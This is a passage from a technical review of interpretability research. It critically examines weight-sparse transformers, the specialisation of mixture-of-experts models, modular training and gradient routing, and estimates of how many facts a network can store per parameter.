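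Their scores measure how well a short Python function picks out the positions where a weight matters. Let CE₀ be the full model's loss and ΔCE the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. For a function f, CE_f is the loss when the weight is restored only where f is true, and CE_¬f is the loss when it is restored only where f is false. The scores are:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / ΔCE

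score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, restoring it only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, and restoring it everywhere else lowers it to 2.3403. Recovery is then 0.75 and inverse is 0.25, so the score is 0.75, which just passes. A function that picked 40% of positions at random would have a recovery of about 0.4, an inverse of about 0.6 and a score of 0.4. Since functions may select at most half of all positions, random ones should score no higher than about 0.5.

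The method still involves a search, because the researchers keep the best of 100 functions for each weight. They retest the chosen function on new text to guard against lucky matches. They sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers, and the table shows how many passed at each stage.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
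| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the strictest, since the average score has to be reliably high across all ten samples. The abstract instead gives 12–31% as the share of weights in sparse models that have a short description, which matches none of the columns. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the ICML conference, gives the rates for a single new sample, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are the safest to use.

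The size of the advantage depends on the test. Drori's sparse model has about twice the dense model's rate on one new sample and more than six times its rate on ten. Part of this increase may be due to measurement, because single weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which makes their scores noisier and less likely to pass a reliability test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still do better among weights with similar effects. The four models also ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the functions, although the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points.

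The comparison between Drori's two models is also less controlled than it appears. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say in one place that the models have the same architecture and in another that they combine a sparse core with a dense output stage. According to Drori's table, the dense model has 128 channels and every sparse one has at least 1,024. The reported sparsity of about 98% matches the model with 1,024 channels, which is eight times as wide as the dense one but has about a third as many nonzero weights. Width could therefore explain some of the difference in readability.

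The method can reveal details that activations don't show. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects, and the other 66 had effects too small to measure. Of the 20, six respond to speech verbs, and three lower the neuron's activation for verbs of thought, such as "believed". Most of the other 11 respond to punctuation.

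### The weights that fail the test

Most nonzero weights fail the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim still conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, because they count zeros, which are missing connections, as explained. In a model that is 99% zeros, explaining 15% of the remaining weights brings the total to 99.15%.

Many of the unexplained weights have very small effects, so failing to explain them matters less. But only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Some of those that failed may have several unrelated roles, and others may have a single role that the short functions can't express. Removing one weight at a time can also hide a weight's importance if another weight does the same job.

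These limits are especially severe for world knowledge. Suppose a weight reduces the loss by 1 whenever a certain rare name appears, which is once in a million tokens. Its average effect is 0.000001, about the smallest the method can distinguish from noise, and the text sample may not contain the name. A sparse model could therefore store a fact in a readable weight, and this test would still count the weight as unexplained.

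## Dividing a network into experts or modules

Explaining a model one weight at a time leaves researchers with millions of small explanations to fit together. If a network divides into parts with separate jobs, they can study one part at a time. A mixture of experts divides the work by running different neurons on different tokens, and a modular network by limiting which neurons connect to each other.

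### How a router chooses experts

In an MoE layer, the router multiplies the residual stream h by a matrix R to get one score for each expert, which is a small MLP:

s = Rh

It keeps the k highest scores, and a softmax typically turns them into gates gᵢ that add up to 1. Only the chosen experts run, and the layer adds up their gated outputs:

output = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(h)

If the router scores four experts 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2, the first two run with gates of 0.73 and 0.27. Each MoE layer has its own router, so a token can be sent to different experts in each layer.

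A router trained only to reduce prediction error may send almost everything to a few experts, so designers usually add a load-balancing penalty. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard form as

αN Σₑ fₑPₑ

where N is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of inputs that expert e receives, Pₑ is its average routing probability and α sets the strength. With four experts, the penalty is α when the load is even and 4α when one expert receives everything. This works against experts for rare subjects. In a layer that picks one of 64 experts per token, the penalty pushes each expert towards 1.6% of all tokens. A subject that makes up 0.01% of the text can't fill an expert, so the expert has to handle other subjects too.

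There are still reasons to expect more specific neurons in an MoE. If each token goes to only one expert, features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other. A neuron for a rare feature also uses less compute, because it runs only when its expert does, so sharing neurons between features saves less compute than it does in a dense layer.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by extending the toy model of superposition to experts. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, arranged as one dense model or as 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model had the most superposition and the 20-expert model had the least. However, the dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of feature rarity, and the gap narrowed with more experts. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support the abstract's suggestion that MoEs may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance".

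The measure of superposition is also questionable. For experts with m dimensions, it is

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

where ‖Wᵉ‖² roughly counts the features that expert e represents. Chaudhari and colleagues define pₑ as the expert's average gate. Gates add up to 1, so the formula averages over experts and then divides by k again. The 4-expert model had k = 1 and the 20-expert model had k = 5, so this division alone could lower the second result fivefold. They attribute the trend to the fraction of experts that are active, but that fraction stayed between 20% and 25% in this comparison.

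They use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, not that each neuron has one meaning. For example, an expert with two neurons could store two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons would respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

They also show that an MoE could in principle avoid superposition entirely by having an expert for every combination of features that can occur together. This would take 190 experts for 20 features with at most two present at a time, and about 17 trillion for 100 features with up to ten present at a time.

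### Monet's quarter of a million experts

One way to make experts more specific is to use many of them. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model designed for this purpose, with 262,144 experts per layer. Its total number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts, because the experts share parts. Each expert combines one half-expert from each of two sets of 512, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible pairs.

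The saving comes from sharing halves between experts, so the experts are not independent. Each half belongs to 512 experts, and training that changes it to improve one expert also changes the other 511.

Narrow experts could also make knowledge easier to remove. According to an independent explanation of *Monet*, the model has experts for Python, biology and toxic text, and researchers can selectively remove such capabilities. If switching off a set of experts removes biology and little else, the model's knowledge of biology depends on those experts. That is useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't mean each expert is monosemantic, because a biology expert could still mix thousands of facts.

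A combination of experts can also have a meaning that its members don't have individually. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a small-scale project that builds on Monet, gives an example in which unit 1 alone means "dog", unit 2 alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Each unit looks fairly specific, but neither can be understood without the other. The project's developer, whose model activates up to 12 experts per layer on each token, proposed checking whether experts are active together more often than expected by chance. Two independent experts that are each active on 10% of tokens should both be active on 1%. A higher rate would not prove that the combination has its own meaning, since a cat expert and a pet-food expert would also often be active together. The developer has trained only models with under a billion parameters and says that monosemantic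 units remain a goal.

### MoE-X

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used few experts and made the activity inside them sparse. Their design, MoE-X, treats an MoE layer as one wide MLP whose activations are the experts' activations multiplied by their gates. Their chess models have eight experts of 2,048 neurons and run two per token, so at most 4,096 of 16,384 neurons are active.

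MoE-X uses a ReLU instead of the smooth GeLU, which reduces the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

MoE-X also changes the router, which picks the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router makes an estimate from the experts' weights. For each input channel i, it treats the weights into an expert's D neurons as random draws from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². For an input x, the expected number of active neurons is then

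D · Φ(Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ / √(Σᵢ σᵢ²xᵢ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the ratio in brackets is −1 for one expert and −2 for another, the estimates are about 325 and 47 active neurons, and the router prefers the second. In practice, the routing scores tracked the true counts closely, with a correlation stronger than −0.95. Few active neurons do not make an expert relevant, however, since an expert that stayed silent would get the best score. The design relies on the prediction loss to prevent this.

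Yang and colleagues tested the design on written records of chess games, because the board provides a known list of facts that a model should represent. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that predicts it best and measured that neuron's F1 score, which is high only if the neuron is active in most cases where the property holds and in few others. Coverage is the average of these scores. A second score, reconstruction, measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

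| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, a standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all the gain in coverage comes from using any MoE, since MoE-X scores only 0.004 above Switch. MoE-X's advantage in reconstruction comes mostly from the ReLU, which raises the score to 0.829 with an ordinary router, while the special router adds only 0.011.

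The MoEs may have better coverage simply because they have four times as many neurons as the dense models, and so more candidates for each property. In a preliminary experiment by the same researchers, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X's, though the two experiments may not be directly comparable. Sparse activity alone did not help in the main comparison, where the dense ReLU model did worse than the GeLU one.

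Monet had a slightly lower loss than MoE-X, but its units were less readable than those of the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect its units are less readable because its experts share parts. SoLU also did poorly, although human raters had found its neurons in language models easier to interpret. Readability evidently depends on the test as well as the architecture.

The researchers then trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a dense GPT-2 model and 18.4 for Switch. The comparison with GPT-2 is uneven because MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million. Switch is the fairer comparison. The small MoE-X was about 6% worse than Switch, and the medium one was about 4% better.

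A detection test on 1,000 random neurons measured readability, using active examples drawn evenly from weak to strong activations. The small MoE-X matched an SAE trained on the small GPT-2. The medium MoE-X did better than the SAE, but this compares models of different sizes.

### Are ordinary experts readable?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, asked whether MoEs built only for efficiency are already easier to interpret. They compared 12 language models, some MoE and some dense, on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX (a typesetting language), code and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on only the k neurons that best distinguish it, with k from 1 to 64. A concept has its own neuron if the classifier works as well with one neuron as with 64.

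In the MoEs, a single neuron often came close to the best score, while the dense models needed several. OLMoE, an open MoE that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so total size alone doesn't explain the difference. Models that run a smaller fraction of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%.

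However, the method favours MoEs in several ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues compared the best layer of a dense model with the best expert from any layer of an MoE. A layer with 64 experts therefore gives 64 chances to find a good neuron, while a dense layer gives only one.

They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent it. The original samples had equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, so a classifier that always predicts the concept would have an F1 of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens sent to an expert have the concept, the same classifier scores 0.95. The filter also shrinks the samples. With 5,000 tokens and 6% of experts active, an expert receives 300 tokens on average, of which 75 are for testing. Some experts receive far fewer and could score well by chance.

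The filter can also hide how widely a concept is spread. If a router divides tokens about chemistry among eight experts, each expert could have a neuron that perfectly detects chemistry in the tokens it receives. To find everything the model does with chemistry, a researcher would still have to find all eight neurons.

Even without these problems, the test shows only that a neuron responds to a given concept, and the same neuron may respond to others. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would pass a test for cats if few of the other examples contained cars. So the study is good evidence that concepts are easier to locate once the router has chosen an expert, but weaker evidence that the neurons are monosemantic.

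### Whole experts as units

Herbst and colleagues then treated each expert as a single unit. They measured an expert's effect on a token by the size of its gated output. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages with the largest effects and the words that the expert promoted there. The language model wrote a one-sentence description of the expert, which they scored with another detection test. For most experts in the three MoEs they examined, the description's F1 score was above 0.8.

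Some experts are surprisingly narrow. One in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran, one in OLMoE completes terms from the rules of role-playing games, and another closes brackets in LaTeX. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in specific tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular words.

But 20 passages are a tiny part of what an expert processes. In Qwen3, the average expert processes about 6% of all tokens. Unless the router selects it very rarely, the expert for Iranian geography must process mostly tokens that have nothing to do with Iranian geography. Its description covers only the passages where its effect is largest. Judging a neuron by its strongest activations has the same limitation.

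The researchers also wrote new sentences in which an expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to that word. OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time, less often than the 87.5% expected for a random expert. The router did consistently choose the expert on sentences that fitted its description, which supports the descriptions as predictions of routing. The researchers didn't remove any experts, so the test doesn't show that the model needs them for those tasks.

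### Meaning in paths and in neurons

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) argues that the sequence of experts a token visits has a clear meaning, while single experts are polysemantic and therefore not the right unit to interpret.

A router in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model computes only Rh, the product of its weight matrix R and the residual stream h. With 32 experts, R has 32 rows, so the router can respond to at most 32 of the stream's thousands of dimensions. One study split the stream into the part that affects the router's output and the part that doesn't. Across six MoE models, the part that affects the router predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The remaining part predicted the next layer's expert 65–75% of the time. Each layer therefore sorts tokens by different information,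 and the experts and attention heads between two routers make new information available to the second.

The sequence of experts chosen for a token across several layers can make finer distinctions than the choice in any one layer. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert for each token in nine middle layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same sequence of top experts, or path, often had related meanings across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python.

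The contrast between experts and paths partly results from group size. In a layer with 32 experts, the average expert is the first choice for over 300,000 of the 10 million tokens, too many to plausibly share one meaning. A path of nine choices has 32⁹ possible values, or about 35 trillion, so very few tokens share the same path. A fairer test would compare experts with equally small groups formed in some other way.

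Ye and colleagues came close to such a test when they clustered tokens by the visible part, the invisible part or the whole stream. Automated scoring rated at least 95% of the clusters as interpretable in all three cases. The visible part stood out because its clusters grouped different words with a similar function. A sample of ten tokens from one of these clusters contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the invisible part, whose clusters mostly repeated a single word.

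The paths tokens take through experts suggest that a readable network may not need a unit for every concept. A model can apparently single out a narrow concept by combining coarse choices, using far fewer experts than concepts. But a path shows only how the model sorts a token. To find out what the model does with the token, researchers still have to explain the neurons in each expert along the path.

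Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the neurons inside experts in six MoEs. They used nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution, including its expert's gate, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, while different groups shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%.

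The neurons for a subject are concentrated in some experts, but most experts served several groups. For a given group, an average of 13–23% of experts had an unusually large share of the neurons selected only for that group, and together these experts held 66–83% of them. Routers tended to send a group's text to experts with many of its neurons, with median correlations between 0.37 and 0.67 (the paper's introduction gives 0.42 to 0.71). The overlap within a subject was 22–40 percentage points higher than the neurons' distribution among experts would predict, so the model relies on particular neurons, not just particular experts.

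Zhou and colleagues removed neurons and confirmed that it matters which ones are kept. When they kept the 75% with the highest combined scores, the models retained 91–98% of their performance. In Qwen3, keeping only half of the neurons reduced the score on short programming problems to 4%. The score was 67% when they chose which half to keep using only tasks that involve writing out an answer.

These results conflict with the idea that experts specialize in subjects, but less with the narrow tasks that Herbst and colleagues describe. An expert that closes brackets would contribute to both mathematics and code, so it would look unspecialized in a comparison of subjects even if it did only one thing. Conversely, a neuron that matters only for medicine could respond to hundreds of unrelated medical concepts. Zhou and colleagues' measurements therefore don't show whether neurons are monosemantic.

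Results from OLMoE's initial training are a reason for caution about describing a whole expert. The ranking of experts by importance barely changed from one checkpoint to the next, with a correlation of 0.99. The ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.94 from one checkpoint to the next and only 0.34 between the first and last. A description of an expert could therefore stay roughly accurate while the computation inside it changed substantially.

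### Penalties that separate the weights

Experts are not modules, because they share the residual stream. To create modules, designers can divide the neurons and channels into groups and add a clustering penalty to the training loss. One form is

λ(1 − W_in / W_all)

where W_all is the sum of all squared weights and W_in is the part that lies within groups. In the dense toy layer with 64 equal weights, half the connections lie within the two halves of the layer, so the penalty is 0.5λ. It falls to zero if training removes every connection between the halves.

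Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, does not need groups chosen in advance. It gives each neuron a position in space and adds the penalty

λ Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two connected neurons and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 costs as much as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1. Training also swaps neurons when this shortens their connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close to each other. Yang and colleagues describe the method as increasing anatomical modularity, which is a property of the wiring.

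Parts of a network can be wired separately and still share a function. For example, two halves with no connections between them could each recognise some of the signs of a cat and have their results added together at the end, in which case neither half would be the cat module.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* collects evidence that fits this concern. Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained image networks to form clusters with few connections between them. The networks had smaller circuits for individual image classes, but their clusters were no more specialised for particular classes. In another study, the built-in modules of toy networks specialised only when the separation between them was extreme.

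### More modular weights, no simpler decisions

*Sparse but Not Simpler* tests the same assumption on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The paper removes 70% or 90% of the weights after training, then trains the model further to recover some of the lost accuracy. Pruning this way is known to make some networks more modular.

To measure modularity, the study divides the units of each MLP into groups and adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group. For the two halves of the dense toy layer, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and for the modular version it is 0. Sparse networks are easier to divide even when the zeros are in random places, so the study also computes the total for shuffled copies of the weights and subtracts the original total from it. The difference is the modularity gap, and a larger gap means more modular weights.

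The gap was 0.27 in the dense model, 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. If modular weights meant modular functions, the circuits for different classes should have become smaller or shared fewer nodes. The study extracted circuits for 100 classes and required the circuits from every model to match that model's own decisions equally closely. It also limited the rescaling by normalisation layers that Drori had warned about.

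| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Nodes in at least 90% of circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% | 2.66% |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.54 | 15.8% | 2.90% |
| 90% of weights removed | 1.03 | 15.8% | 3.11% |

The circuits in the pruned models were slightly larger and shared slightly more nodes. They contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models. Further training without pruning also enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, which accounts for part of the increase.

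The circuits captured something important about the classes. In a model pruned to 70% without further training, restoring the weights inside a class's original circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Meaningless circuits are therefore unlikely to explain the lack of simplification. The small increase in size is less certain, because it disappeared for one of the heavily pruned models when the study replaced nodes' activations with their activations on other images instead of with averages.

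Removing 90% of the weights produced the most modular model but also lowered accuracy from 84% to about 62%. The study does not rule out a benefit from training with sparse or modular weights from the start. It suggests that its results differ from Gao and colleagues' because training can organise a computation around missing connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that has already formed, but it does not test this explanation.

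### Choosing what each module learns

With clustering penalties and pruning, training determines what each module does. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which lets the designer choose. Each training example normally adjusts every weight that affected the prediction. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example.

In the modular toy layer, a designer could let biology text adjust only neurons 1 to 4 and all other text adjust only neurons 5 to 8. All eight neurons would still run on every token, unlike in an MoE. If the method worked as intended, deleting neurons 1 to 4 after training would remove what the layer had learned from the biology text and leave most of the rest.

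Researchers would then know where a body of knowledge is stored without searching for it, but the designer has to choose the categories and label the training text. The labels also might not separate the knowledge completely, since a model can learn some biology from text about cooking or sport. And the method determines only which neurons learn from a subject, so the neurons assigned to biology could still store thousands of facts in superposition.

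## How many facts a network can store, and the cost of one neuron per fact

Researchers could read individual facts from the neurons assigned to a subject only if each fact had its own neuron. Whether that is practical depends on how much a dense network can store in the same number of weights. Researchers measure this in bits per parameter, the stored information divided by the number of weights. For example, a fact that picks out one of 200 equally likely cities carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits.

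### Counting bits with invented people

Bits of real knowledge are hard to count because a model can guess some facts from others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people. Each person has a name from a pool of 160 million and a random gender, birth date (67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263). Excluding the name, these facts come to 47.6 bits per person. They turned the facts into short biographies using randomly chosen sentence templates, and trained GPT-2-style models only on these biographies.

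They then calculated

bits per parameter = N [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people, P is the number of weights, N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses p₁ and p₂ are the model's average total errors on a person's name and attributes, respectively, excluding filler such as "was born on". If the model recalls every attribute with certainty, p₂ is zero and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. If it gives each correct combination a probability of 1 in 1,024, each person contributes ten bits fewer. Knowing which names exist adds about 7.3 bits per person when there are a million people.

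Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, no model could reach the same losses with less information in its weights. The proof requires random data, because a designer could build any fixed list of facts into the architecture.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at 2 to 2.3 bits stored per parameter, whatever their depth or width. They recalled the facts almost perfectly when storing all of them required at most 1.8 bits per parameter. The facts about a million people take up about 55 million bits, so roughly 30 million parameters are enough to store them.

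The models could also use this knowledge to answer questions. The researchers fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The results largely matched what the models had memorised, except that accuracy was about 1.2 times lower in models at their capacity limit. This required training on varied wordings of each biography. Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that models trained on a single fixed biography per person could recite the text but answered almost no questions about it.

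Dense models use much of the space in their weights to store knowledge. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits barely affected capacity, so at least a quarter of the bits in the rounded weights held knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Removing all the MLP layers did not lower the capacity ratio after 1,000 exposures, so attention weights can store facts too. Even if a network had a readable memory made of neurons, its attention weights might still store some of the facts in a form that nobody can read.

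### Rare facts take more room

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, not one pass through the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times. Most facts appear much less often. With 100 exposures, the peak capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Irrelevant text reduced capacity further. In one test, seven eighths of the training text described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for those facts was 20 times lower than without the irrelevant text. Even with 1,000 exposures, it was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no irrelevant text. Starting each useful passage with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. A web address that identifies a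 page as coming from Wikipedia could have the same effect.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain. The comparison assumes that their words, about 20.5 billion in total, carry less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each and that training presents every fact often enough.

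*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a much larger estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024), who calculated that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections of facts and different amounts of training, so neither establishes how many parameters world knowledge requires in general.

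### Why random strings give a higher figure

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. If a trained model assigns a sequence probability p, a compression program could use the model to store that sequence in −log₂ p bits. The model has therefore memorised 704 + log₂ p bits of it. For a sequence it has memorised completely, p is 1 and the result is 704 bits.

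The researchers added this up over all the sequences and increased the dataset size until the total stopped growing. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter, with individual models between 2.9 and 3.9. The paper's headline figure is 3.6. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not store anything.

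Partial credit doesn't explain the gap between 2 and 3.6, because both methods give it, but the tasks differ. A random sequence always appears in the same form, and the model only has to continue it. The wording and order of a biography vary, so the model has to find the name and retrieve whichever attribute comes next. Allen-Zhu and Li also count only names and attributes, although their models have to use some weights to learn the sentence templates.

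Training length may also matter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so each sequence in a dataset of 36,000 would appear about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for each biographical fact. Neither paper separates these effects. For world knowledge, 2 bits is the more relevant figure, because a useful fact must be retrievable from its subject's name in new contexts.

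The figure also varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with a family of tiny transformers that memorised random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The smallest model stored only about 4,900 bits.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.0 bits per adapter weight. The largest dataset gave the highest reading, so the true capacity may be higher.

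That paper also shows that a capacity test can miss learning. On a smaller Qwen model, training cut the average compressed length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. The adapter had learned what random text looks like in general, but no training sequence compressed below 704 bits, so the test recorded a capacity of zero.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. It cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That range alone makes the estimates uncertain by a factor of two.

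### Adding facts together in one matrix

A network can store this much because many facts can share the same weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show how this works for a single weight matrix. Each subject x has a vector eₓ of length 1, and each answer y has a vector u_y. If f(x) is the correct answer for subject x, the matrix is

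W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

Each term in the sum is a full matrix that stores one fact, so adding a fact changes every weight slightly. To look up a subject, the layer multiplies its vector by W:

W eₓ = u_f(x) + Σ_(x′≠x) (eₓ′·eₓ) u_f(x′)

The first term is the correct answer, and the rest is interference from the other facts. The model then outputs the answer whose vector overlaps most with the result.

Suppose there are 10,000 facts with different answers, and all the vectors are random and have 1,000 dimensions. The correct answer scores about 1, while wrong answers typically score within about 0.1 of zero. Even the highest wrong score is usually only about 0.4, so the lookup works. But each of the million weights contains a contribution from all 10,000 facts, so no single weight reveals any of them.

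Nichani and colleagues prove that with random d-dimensional vectors, the number of facts a matrix can store grows in proportion to its number of weights, d², up to logarithmic factors. If each subject instead has its own coordinate, the matrix can store only d facts, which in the example means 1,000 instead of 10,000.

The smaller memory is completely readable if each answer also has its own coordinate. Each subject then has a single nonzero weight, whose position gives the answer. Only 1,000 of the million weights are nonzero, so the memory uses one nonzero weight per fact, while the superposed memory needs 100 weights per fact. The readable memory is less efficient if zeros are counted, because it then uses 1,000 weights per fact.

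An MLP with m neurons can store a number of facts roughly proportional to md. Nichani and colleagues use random weights to read the subject and a nonlinear function to reduce the overlap between different subjects. For example, the function can turn an overlap of 0.1 into 0.1³, or 0.001, which lets the MLP store more facts. No neuron represents a particular subject. Nichani and colleagues also prove that attention weights can store the facts instead, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results for models without MLPs.

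### How closely theory matches trained layers

Trained layers are much more efficient than this construction. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction that needs 5 to 150 times fewer weights. One part of the MLP converts each subject into a short code for its answer, and a second part expands the code into the answer's full vector. The code only has to distinguish one answer from another, so its individual numbers don't need to mean anything.

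Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, a paper by many of the same researchers, examine the margin by which the correct answer beats the best wrong one. For random vectors, they prove that

margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts and C is a constant. To keep this bound above zero as F grows, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to F log F. A counting argument, like the one that limits computation with superposed features, shows that no design can do fundamentally better if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. One dense neuron per fact would need 2dF weights. In a large model d is in the thousands, while log₂ F is only 20 for a million facts and 30 for a billion.

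In Garcia and colleagues' experiments, a transformer could use the stored facts only when the margin was clearly above zero, because attention mixes other tokens into the subject's vector before the MLP receives it. The MLP also needs more weights when the vectors cluster together, as they do in real language models.

When tested alone, the most efficient constructed MLP still needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained one. The theory therefore explains how capacity grows with size better than it explains why trained networks need so few weights, and so far it covers only a single layer.

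The same paper shows that people can replace superposed facts without being able to read them. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to use a separately trained MLP that stored who wrote which book. They then trained a new MLP with 10% of the facts changed and swapped it in. This method scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines successful edits, unchanged facts and reworded prompts, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Perplexity on the rest of the text rose by only 2%. A designer can therefore control the stored facts as a whole, but only if the designer already has a complete list of them.

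### Looking for facts neuron by neuron

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to read facts directly from the neurons of a trained model. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, prompts about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

The researchers found that two early attention layers copy the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then turn the two names into a vector from which a simple classifier can read the sport. This part of the model gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes even when the researchers bypassed the remaining layers.

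The team at Google DeepMind first considered whether single neurons detect full names. A neuron could compute the AND of "Michael" and "Jordan" and then output all the facts the model stores about Michael Jordan. Each neuron could do this for several athletes, so that the model would need fewer neurons.

Three tests contradicted this explanation. First, if each neuron did the whole job, blocking the connections between the five layers should not reduce performance, but it did. Second, the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, but the neurons' effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that were both years. Third, the neurons that contribute directly to the answer should combine the names themselves, but earlier layers had already done most of the combining. For the typical neuron of this kind, only about 23% of the response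 to the combination came from its own nonlinear function.

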